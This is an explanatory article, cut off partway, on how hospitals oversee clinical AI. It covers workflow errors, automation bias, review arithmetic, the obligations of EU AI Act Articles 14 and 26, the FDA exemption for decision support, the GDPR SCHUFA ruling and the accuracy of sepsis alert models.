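# Human oversight of AI in clinical workflows: defining the loop, the overseer and the principles

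## What a clinical workflow with AI consists of, and what overseeing it means

Human oversight of clinical AI means monitoring what an AI system does in patient care and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. Health systems use two broad forms of AI. Predictive AI estimates the chance of a future event, such as sepsis or a heart attack, from patient data. Generative AI produces and extracts text, for example to draft visit notes, reply to messages and summarise charts. Neither form does much alone, because its effect depends on the steps around it. A risk score, for instance, depends on which measurements reached the model, and it has no effect until other software turns it into an alert and somebody acts on that alert. Oversight therefore needs to cover the workflow chain, which is the sequence of technologies and people that turns patient data into an action, such as an alert, a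 prescription or a refusal of payment.

### From blood test to order

A doctor on a hospital ward orders a blood test for a patient with an infection. A nurse draws the sample and an analyser in the laboratory measures it. The laboratory's information system sends the result to the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' records and carries most orders and messages. A risk model takes the result from the EHR, along with the patient's pulse, blood pressure and medications, and computes the probability that the patient will deteriorate within a day. If the probability is above a set threshold, the EHR shows the ward nurse an alert. The nurse examines the patient and calls the doctor, who orders antibiotics or a transfer to intensive care. The model and its alert are an example of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians or patients information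 or advice about a particular patient's care.

An error can enter this chain at any step, often before any AI is involved. A 2026 laboratory audit, *Partitioning All-Cause Pre-Analytical Laboratory Rejections*, attributes roughly 46% to 68% of all laboratory errors to the steps before the analyser, where people still do much of the handling. For example, someone may use the wrong tube, or fluid from a drip may dilute the sample. *When Numbers Lie* (2025) reports a case in which such an error produced a falsely low haemoglobin result that led to unnecessary interventions. A risk model that works correctly would still give a wrong score for such a sample.

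Errors in the links between computers are harder to notice. QRISK2 is a formula that British GPs use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, partly to decide who should be offered statins. SystmOne, a GP record system from the company TPP, could fill in the QRISK2 calculator from the patient's record. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), reported that errors in the mapping of codes had made some scores too high and others too low. The formula was sound, but errors arose as data passed from the record to the calculator. According to a letter to GPs that Pulse published, scores were correct whenever a clinician cleared the calculator and typed in the data by hand, but scores since 2009 may have been inaccurate. The fault affected up to 270,000 patients, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), though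 the MHRA judged the overall risk to them low. The wrong scores appeared on GPs' screens as plausible percentages, and may have led some patients to take statins they didn't need or go without statins they did need.

Mappings can also break after launch. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes a live system at Stanford that predicted the result of a genetic test for blood cancers. An order for the test set off a hidden alert in the record, which triggered a request for the patient's data, and a model on a cloud server returned a prediction. During the study, an update to the record software changed the names of medications, but the model's accuracy held up that time. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a 2026 intensive-care study, reports that two laboratory variables were mapped to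 the wrong source, among several other defects. Each defect changed a reported number without producing an error message.

A chain can decay without a single identifiable fault. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four hospital AI systems for 18 to 24 months after launch. All four got worse, although nobody changed the models, their thresholds or their intended use. One of them predicted transfer to intensive care. Its AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), fell from 0.82 to 0.78. Its calibration slope, which should be close to 1 if the predicted probabilities are neither too extreme nor too moderate, fell from 1.01 to 0.71. The model still ranked patients tolerably well, but its probabilities became less accurate, and alert thresholds are applied to those probabilities. The decline tracked missing and late inputs, such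 as recent vital signs and laboratory values still pending when the model ran, much more closely than it tracked changes in the patients. These are correlations from four systems in one organisation, so they do not prove that the missing data caused the decline, but they suggest checking the inputs first.

At the last step in the chain, the alert can reach the wrong person or arrive at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to verify a new patient's home medications that appears when physicians open the task before the pharmacists have finished their part.

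### The loop, the overseer and the principle

A hospital cannot watch every link in a workflow chain with equal care, so it has to choose which ones to focus on. The loop is the part of the chain that an organisation puts under human oversight. It has a stated start, a stated end and a point of intervention where a person can still change what happens. In the ward example, the loop might start when the model produces a score and end when the doctor signs an order, with the nurse's examination of the patient as the point of intervention.

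The point where the loop starts determines which errors people can see. A GP who sees only a reasonable-looking QRISK2 score has little reason to doubt it. If the loop had started one step earlier, at the coded entries in the record, an occasional check could have compared automatic scores with hand-entered ones for the same patients, which would have shown the difference.

The overseer is the person or group assigned to watch the loop, with the power to correct or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce risk. They stress that an organisation has to designate people for it, train them and give them a place in its structure. They separate a task layer, where people do the work with the AI, from an oversight layer that watches the work. When an AI tool flags bleeding on head scans, the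 radiologist who reads the scan belongs to the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits the readings and a safety officer who checks whether the tool is gradually getting worse belong to the oversight layer. One person can hold both roles, such as a radiologist who overrides a wrong flag and then reports the pattern. Gaube and colleagues are most concerned about designs that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

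The deployer usually appoints the overseer. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system, such as a hospital or an insurer, rather than the developer that built it. An oversight principle is a general rule for how the overseer and the loop should work, stated precisely enough to check whether a hospital follows it. "Whoever approves an output can see the data behind it" meets this definition, whereas "Clinicians remain responsible" is too vague to check.

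### In, on and out of the loop

"Human in the loop" means a person must approve, change or reject each AI output before it takes effect. "Human on the loop" means the system acts without prior approval while a person monitors it and can step in. "Human out of the loop" means the system decides and acts with no human review of the case. A delegated action is one that the AI may carry out within set limits without approval of the individual case.

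Usage of the labels varies, and a label can obscure how the oversight works. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, describe oversight on the loop as asynchronous, with people reviewing selected actions shortly after they occur and cases that the system escalates to them. In their "automated" category, some cases still go to staff. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, add "human in command" for cases where people keep ultimate authority. Their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's predictions about safety in a clinical trial, which others would call human in the loop. It is safer to ask when a person reviews the system's work, which cases they review, and what power they have to change the outcome.

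Review can take place before an output takes effect (prior review) or afterwards (retrospective review), and retrospective review can cover all outputs or a sample. "Human in the loop" implies prior review. Retrospective review can still help the patient affected if the action is reversible and the reviewer is quick. For example, a clerk can reopen a refused payment, but nobody can take back an injected dose. Its other benefit is preventing later errors. A hospital that audits one in ten delegated actions has a human on the loop, even though nobody reviews the other nine.

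Many hospitals run an AI system in silent deployment before live use. The system processes real patients' data as they arrive and logs its outputs, but clinicians do not see them, so they do not affect care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a failure caught this way. The model read kidney ultrasounds of infants and predicted which swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. It reached an AUROC of 0.90 on held-back cases from the original data. On new patients in the silent trial it scored 0.50, no better than chance, because it labelled every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger, so the team added age and the side of the kidney to the model, but this barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and the score rose to 0.85 once the team converted them.

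Silent deployment cannot test how people respond to an AI's output, since nobody acts on it. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) points out that a silent run therefore cannot show that pathologists' workload has fallen. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies and finds that they mostly measured technical performance, with relatively little on how people and software would interact.

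### Why watching is hard

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical decision support. Experiments with mammogram readers have since measured its size. It produces errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a clinician does nothing because the system gave no alert. *Deciding with the machine* (2026), a nursing paper, gives the example of a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has flagged nothing. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating decision support, states that the bias is strongest under time pressure and with systems that have been accurate in the past, and that clinical expertise does not reliably prevent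 it in routine tasks. A better model may therefore not make oversight easier, especially since clinicians get less practice at finding errors when there are fewer of them.

Alert fatigue occurs when staff pay less attention to alerts because most of them need no action. It can often arise simply because the predicted event is rare. *P-WIN deployment* (2026) describes a silent run of a model that predicted critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. Only 4% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check about 25 to find one real event. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system. Those rates suggest fatigue, but an override alone is weak evidence of it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership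 and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that a nurse may dismiss an alert because it duplicates another or because the patient is a known exception. To find out whether staff have stopped reading alerts, a hospital has to look at the reasons for overrides and at what happened to the patients.

Aviation faced the problem of overseeing reliable machines decades before medicine did. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by clinicians and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, describes an "automation paradox": automation erodes its users' skill and awareness, which creates a need for more automation. On Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in 2013, the pilots relied on the auto-throttle to hold the aircraft's speed and did not realise that they had misconfigured it. The aircraft became too slow to fly and crashed at San Francisco. People are bad at long passive watching,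 as Gaube and colleagues also note, so airlines give pilots active tasks rather than just telling them to pay attention. Pilots measure and record altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and compare the figures with the flight plan. They also fly by hand when conditions allow and train for failures in simulators. When they no longer understand what the automation is doing, they must reduce it step by step or switch it off.

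Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Unlike aircraft, patients are not standardised. An automatic landing system also has certified limits on wind and weather, whereas generative AI can be wrong in fluent prose with no warning. The active checks seem to transfer best to clinical work.

### How many errors get through

A simple formula shows what these weaknesses cost:

**Errors reaching patients = N × e × (1 − r × d × a)**

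If an AI system produces N outputs with error rate e, N × e of them are wrong. Reviewers look at a share r of these wrong outputs and notice the error in each with probability d. Somebody then corrects a noticed error in time with probability a. Oversight therefore removes a share r × d × a of the errors, and the rest get through.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 2%, or 20, are wrong. The values below are illustrative.

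| Arrangement | r | d | a | Errors corrected | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output reviewed | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| Random tenth reviewed | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 18.9 |
| Every output reviewed, by tired reviewers | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Every output reviewed, mostly too late | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

Even when fairly good reviewers check everything, nearly half the errors get through, because the three factors multiply. A hospital that raises r without adding staff may also lower d and end up in the third row when it planned for the first.

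Gaube and colleagues' framework helps explain where d and a come from. To notice an error, the overseer must have the relevant information available, detect it and interpret it correctly. To correct the error, the overseer needs authority, skill and willingness, and an intervention must still be feasible. For the miscoded QRISK2 scores, d was probably close to zero for any GP who saw only the final percentage, however conscientious.

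The formula treats e as fixed, although Kopanitsa's four systems drifted. It also assumes that the reviewed outputs are chosen at random. If software selects a tenth of the outputs and that tenth contains half the errors, r should be 0.5, and 14.6 errors get through instead of 18.9.

The strongest assumption is that reviewers never make a correct output wrong. When a system's error rate is low, the reviewers' own error rate matters a great deal. In the example, 980 outputs are correct. If reviewers check them all and wrongly change 1%, they add 9.8 errors, and the total reaching patients rises from 9.2 to 19.0, almost as many as with no review. Such mistakes are a realistic concern. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and human staff both extracted hospital quality measures from records. In nearly half of their disagreements, the AI was correct and the human was wrong.

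### Three questions for every case

1. Where does the process that needs human oversight begin and end? The answer fixes which errors an overseer can find at all, and whether there is still time to act on them.
2. Who is fit to oversee it? The overseer needs the knowledge to notice an error and the authority to correct it, and one person may have only half of that.
3. Which principles make the oversight work? They have to keep d and a high on an ordinary night shift, months after launch, when the system has been right for weeks.

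## What European and American law requires of the overseer

Legislators in Europe and the United States have set some binding rules that affect how hospitals oversee clinical AI. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the decisions that computers may make about people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and whether it treats decision support as a device depends partly on whether a clinician can check the advice.

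A hypothetical example helps to compare them. A hospital buys a model that estimates a ward patient's chance of kidney injury within 48 hours. The hospital's IT team then adds a rule to the EHR that, when the estimate passes 30%, suspends the patient's ibuprofen, which can harm the kidneys, and orders a blood test.

### Article 14: what the product must let an overseer do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, the Act's word for the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article lists five abilities that the product must give the overseer.

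The first duty is to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies. An overseer of the kidney model would need to know, for instance, whether the developer had tested it on patients who already have kidney disease. The overseer would also need to see when a blood result is missing or three days old. This duty concerns the operation of the AI system, so it may not cover a fault elsewhere, as when the GP record system gave wrong codes to a QRISK2 formula that was working as designed.

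The second ability is to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. This is probably the weakest of the five, because knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. The airlines that Ong and colleagues describe give pilots regular measurements to make instead of relying on awareness. A provider could copy them by asking the doctor for an estimate before showing the score, but Article 14 doesn't require anything so specific.

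The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 30% should mean that about 30 in 100 patients with that score go on to have a kidney injury. If the model's calibration has worsened, as in Kopanitsa's intensive-care example, an overseer who takes the percentages literally will misread them, even if the original instructions were good.

Fourth, the overseer must be free to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not to use the system at all in a particular situation. Reversal only works if it happens in time. If the system stops ibuprofen, a doctor can restart it at the next drug round with little harm done, but if it stops an epilepsy drug, the patient could have a seizure before anyone checks.

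The last ability is to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". In the example, switching off the model would leave some patients' prescriptions suspended with nobody reviewing them. A safe stop would need a list of those patients and someone to decide each case.

These duties correspond fairly well to the formula for errors that get through. Understanding, awareness and interpretation raise d, the chance that a reviewer notices an error. The powers to override and stop raise a, the chance that somebody corrects it in time. Article 14 sets no value for r, the share of outputs that people review, and doesn't specify whether review must be prior or retrospective. It also sets no minimum number of reviewers for medicine. Its only such minimum is for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places,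 where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The wording also requires only that the product reach the deployer in a form that "enables" oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate". A developer can meet this requirement even if the overseers at a particular hospital notice almost nothing. How much they notice depends largely on whom the hospital appoints and how it organises their work.

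### Article 26: whom the hospital must appoint

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The article doesn't define these four terms, so a hospital has to work out what they mean for each system.

For the kidney model, competence means knowing enough about kidney injury and drugs to recognise an implausible score. A ward pharmacist or doctor would probably have this knowledge, but a software engineer would not. Training covers this model, including the patients on whom it performs badly. Authority is harder to arrange. A junior doctor can usually restart one patient's ibuprofen but can't switch off the rule for the whole hospital. The IT department can switch it off but can't judge whether it should. The hospital would need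 either one person with both powers or a written agreement that the IT department will act on the pharmacist's instructions, including at night. Support presumably includes time, since a pharmacist who must check 60 suspensions in an hour has one minute for each and no time for other work.

The Act sets no minimum staffing, hours of cover or qualifications, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An amendment has also weakened Article 4, which now requires providers and deployers to support their staff's "AI literacy" but not to guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26(2) still requires the people assigned to oversight to be competent, so a general online course for all staff would probably not satisfy it.

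Article 26 also gives the hospital duties beyond appointing the overseer. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty over the earlier steps in the workflow. A hospital that maps the wrong laboratory variable to the kidney model would arguably breach this duty, even if the model had no fault. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

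It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. A hospital that deletes its logs after only six months loses the baseline it needs to detect the kind of gradual decline that Kopanitsa followed.

*The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites an EU survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for these duties. Breaches of the high-risk rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

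### When the duties reach medical devices

Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026 as the date for the high-risk duties. That was correct when they wrote, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed those duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text of the amendments.

The new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the triage of emergency patients and risk assessment for health insurance, the duties start on 2 December 2027. Annex I lists product laws, including the EU regulations on medical devices and on laboratory tests. AI in those products is high-risk if the product law requires an outside body to assess it, as the device rules do for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The duties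 for these products start on 2 August 2028, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. The kidney model would most likely belong to this group. An emergency triage tool that is also a device could fall into both groups, and the earlier date would then seem to apply.

If a system is on the market before the date the Act sets for it, the Act applies only once the system's design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A private hospital could therefore use an unchanged 2027 model indefinitely without any duty under Article 26, but a hospital that counts as a public authority could do so only until the 2030 deadline.

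Whether the duties will apply to medical devices at all is less certain. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by Section B, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the device regulations that would move them from Section A to Section B, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains. The high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

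In the Omnibus negotiations, Parliament wanted to integrate the AI requirements fully into the product laws, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep both sets of rules. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that the Council prevailed. Only machinery moved to Section B. *Artificial intelligence*, by Team-NB, the association of bodies that certify devices, confirms that the Act's requirements still apply directly to medical AI.

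The device reform has reopened the question. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing bodies, objected to that version's exemptions from the AI Act. Its *Medizinprodukte* warns that the Council's position, adopted on 8 December 2026, would also lower the safety requirements for AI. According to a progress report from the Council of the European Union (2026), Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027, after which the two institutions would have to agree on a text. The date in force is August 2028, but hospitals shouldn't treat it as settled.

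The choice of section matters more for the hospital than for the developer. Team-NB points out that a move to Section B would have transferred the AI requirements into the device regulations, so developers would have faced much the same demands. But those regulations mainly address manufacturers, while Article 26 addresses deployers, so the duty to appoint a competent overseer could have disappeared for devices. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit certain requirements because a product law already gives equivalent protection. The list of requirements it may limit includes Article 14 but not Article 26.

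### The FDA: a reviewer can change what the software is

American federal device law has no equivalent of Article 26. Its main influence on oversight comes earlier, through the question of whether software is a device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, a software function must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
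2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the intent is not for the professional to rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition makes the reviewer part of the legal test. Suppose two companies sell the same kidney model. One shows a doctor the score, the blood results and drugs it is based on, the supporting studies, and which data are missing. The other sends an instruction to the EHR with no clinician in between. The first company's software may not count as a device, so it may not need FDA review before launch. The second company can't use the exemption, even though its model makes the same errors. Software that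 advises patients directly can't use it either, because the law requires a professional.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. For the fourth, it recommends telling the clinician what the software is for, which patients it suits, what data it needs, how its logic works in plain language and how well it performed in validation. This applies even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary. Urgency also counts against the exemption, since a clinician who has to act within minutes has little time for review. The kidney model has a stronger case on this point because it predicts 48 hours ahead.

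The FDA relaxed the third condition in its 2026 revision. In the 2022 version, it had read "recommendations" to exclude software that gives one specific answer, which encouraged developers to list several options even when only one made sense. It had also treated a risk score for a particular disease as too specific, so the kidney model would probably have been a device. The FDA now says it will use "enforcement discretion" for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software is still legally a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements against it.

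The reasoning behind the exemption is partly sound, because a clinician who can see why the software suggests something has a real chance of catching a mistake. But the test covers what the developer intends and what the clinician is able to do, not what clinicians actually do after months of seeing accurate scores. The same software could qualify in a hospital with attentive reviewers and in one where tired reviewers miss most of the errors.

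American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. If the exemption means the kidney software isn't a device, that duty doesn't apply to it, and the FDA may never learn of a pattern of harm across several hospitals. State law covers other areas, including insurers' use of AI, AI-written patient messages in California and the waivers that allow AI prescribing in Utah.

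### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

European data protection law is stricter about reviewers who merely follow the machine's output. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Organisations long assumed that having a person at the end of the process meant the article did not apply. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected a version of that argument in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21).

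SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sends this to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. It told her the score and described the method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, since the bank decided whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

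The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly partly because, if only the bank's refusal counted, the person would have no useful right to an explanation. The bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

Under the ruling, the legally important decision in a workflow chain can occur several steps before a person signs off. Suppose that one AI system extracts a patient's drug history from clinical notes, the kidney model uses that history to produce a score, and the score triggers a suspension order that a doctor signs. If the doctor almost always signs, the score may be the decision, and the duties under Article 22 attach to whoever is responsible for producing it. The extraction step is less likely to count as the decision because it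 supplies only one input among many. But an error in that step, such as a missed drug, still passes into the score, so a lawyer who traces the chain back only as far as the decision could miss the source of the error.

The ruling concerned a credit agency, and the Court's answer referred to a third party that uses a score to start, carry out or end a contract, so applying it to treatment is an inference. The reasoning about gaps in protection seems to apply best where an outside company produces the score and keeps its method secret. The effect on the patient must also be significant. Suspending an important medicine might qualify, but an extra blood test probably wouldn't. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that doctors are agreeing out of habit, because doctors who agree with a good model 99% of the time may be thinking carefully each time. To tell the difference, the hospital would need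 to know how long doctors spend on each case, whether they open the underlying data and whether they reject the scores that turn out to be wrong.

If Article 22 applies, it restricts hospitals more than banks. Solely automated decisions are lawful only under certain exceptions, and those that use health data generally need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. European data protection authorities have said that a review counts as human involvement only if it is meaningful and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. This standard already applies, whereas the similar requirement in Article 26(2) does not yet.

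### The kidney score under each regime

The hospital could connect the same kidney model to the ward in several ways, and the legal position depends on which one it chooses.

| Arrangement | FDA exemption | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act, from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor sees the score and its basis, then decides about the ibuprofen | Possible | Unlikely to apply if doctors exercise real judgement | Articles 14 and 26 apply |
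| EHR prepares the order and a doctor signs it | Possible, if the doctor can review the basis | May apply if signing is routine and the effect is significant | Articles 14 and 26 apply |
| EHR suspends the drug and a pharmacist reviews a list later | Not available | Applies if the effect is significant | Articles 14 and 26 apply, and the hospital may take on the provider's duties |

The hospital's IT team built the third arrangement. Its weak point under the AI Act is the rule that turns a score into an action. The Act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so "if the score passes 30%, suspend ibuprofen" is probably not an AI system on its own. The developer may have designed and tested the model only to inform a doctor, and it's possible that no one has assessed the model and the rule together. The hospital must follow the developer's instructions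 for use, so connecting the model this way breaches Article 26(1) if those instructions don't allow automatic orders. If the change amounts to a substantial modification, the hospital becomes a provider, and the original developer must then cooperate and share the known limitations and failure modes.

American law has a similar gap at the same link. The FDA looks mainly at what a developer intends its product to do. A developer that sells an exempt score for doctors to read may not know that a hospital has connected it to an automatic order. The FDA has also traditionally paid little attention to software that hospitals configure for their own use.

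The loop therefore starts and ends in different places under each regime. Under the AI Act, it covers the product and the input data that the hospital controls. Under the FDA's approach, it covers a software function and the professional who reads its output. Under the GDPR, it runs from the effect on a person back to the step that largely determined that effect. The GDPR is therefore the only one of the three that covers the chain across several organisations, though only for significant decisions. None of them requires anyone to check the whole route from blood sample to suspended drug.

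European and American law also differ on the overseer. An American developer can rely on whichever clinician receives the advice. In Europe, Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires the hospital to assign somebody suitable, and the test under data protection law is whether that person's review could really have changed the outcome. The best principle for the kidney model is that the person who approves a suspension can see its basis, has the power and time to refuse it, and sometimes does refuse. This combines the two European tests with the FDA's fourth condition.

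Regulators have not fixed every detail, so the hospital must still decide whether a pharmacist checks each suspension before the next dose is due or checks a sample each Friday, who can switch off the rule at three in the morning, and how often someone compares the blood results in the model's input with those in the laboratory system. It must also choose the acceptance rate or review time at which it will conclude that its doctors have stopped reading what they accept.

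## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar et al., 2024) cites an estimate that it kills about 11 million people a year worldwide. Antibiotics and fluids help more the earlier patients get them, but doctors have no definitive test for sepsis, and early signs such as a fast pulse also occur in many patients who don't have it. Hundreds of American hospitals therefore run a model that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff.

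Hospitals differ on who should receive the alert. Some show it to whichever clinician opens the patient's record. Duke University Hospital assigned the alerts to a nurse who watches all the emergency patients on a tablet and telephones the doctor.

### From vital signs to antibiotics

The workflow chain resembles the earlier one for a deteriorating ward patient. A nurse enters the patient's pulse, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate in the EHR, and the laboratory adds blood results, including the white cell count and lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues are short of oxygen. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the record-software company Epic Systems, uses these data to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score above the hospital's threshold triggers an alert. If a doctor agrees that infection is likely, they order antibiotics, fluids and blood cultures,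 which test for bacteria in the blood, and a nurse gives the drugs.

Delays are common in the last steps. The American Medicare programme checks whether hospitals complete a "bundle" of sepsis tests and treatments within three and six hours. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports on 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department before the hospital introduced its AI. Within three hours, 90% had a blood culture but only 62% had antibiotics. Most of these patients had already been tested for infection, so earlier detection alone could not have closed the gap. A loop that ended when somebody acknowledged the alert would leave out giving antibiotics, the step where many patients were waiting.

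### Signals that come from the clinicians

In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test of the first Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. An alert could help most when doctors have not treated a patient's sepsis promptly, but the model identified only 183 such patients.

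Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis but objects to its definition of sepsis, which used only billing codes. Results from other hospitals were closer to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

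*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later Michigan study, tested how much the model's accuracy depended on timing. The model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers included predictions from the whole stay. According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, accuracy fell to 62% when they used only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

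The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) offers the explanation that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' own suspicion. A doctor who suspects infection orders a lactate test or starts an antibiotic. These orders raise the model's score, which then triggers an alert about something the doctor already suspected. Epic replied that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published evidence of benefit.

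This problem is hard to remove completely because researchers also use clinicians' actions to define sepsis. Studies of health records usually apply the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require worsening organ function and evidence that somebody suspected an infection, such as a culture order and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treats never counts as a case. Patients may also meet the criteria late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and, on average, recommended antibiotics seven hours before the patients met Sepsis-3. A model that predicts the Sepsis-3 time four hours ahead could therefore alert three hours after those clinicians would have acted.

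Developers have a reason to keep clinicians' orders among a model's inputs, since Duke's team found that the orders made its model, Sepsis Watch, more accurate. But an emergency doctor at Duke, interviewed for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), could predict its calls. Whenever the doctor ordered blood cultures, a call from Sepsis Watch came about an hour later.

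### Late charting

Data entry can delay an alert, however accurate the model is. When Sepsis Watch launched, it used only data that nurses had verified, with no direct feed from bedside monitors. Suppose a nurse measures a low blood pressure at 14:05 but is too busy to enter it until 14:50. A model that runs every hour reads it at 15:00. If the alert appears only when somebody next opens the patient's record, at 15:30, the patient has lost 85 minutes, nearly half of the three hours the bundle allows.

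Missing blood tests have a similar effect. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the second version of its model during a patient's first hour unless a full blood count is available. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at four health systems for this reason. Those patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model could give a reliable score.

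The loop therefore needs to start when somebody takes the measurement, and the overseer needs to see both that time and the time the value reached the record. COMPOSER, a model at UC San Diego, has partial safeguards. It labels a case "indeterminate" when the data differ too much from its training data, and a dashboard tracks the median of each input. These checks could reveal a change of units or a broken laboratory feed, but they would not reveal that one patient's blood pressure reading reached the record 45 minutes late.

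### Alerts to whoever opens the record

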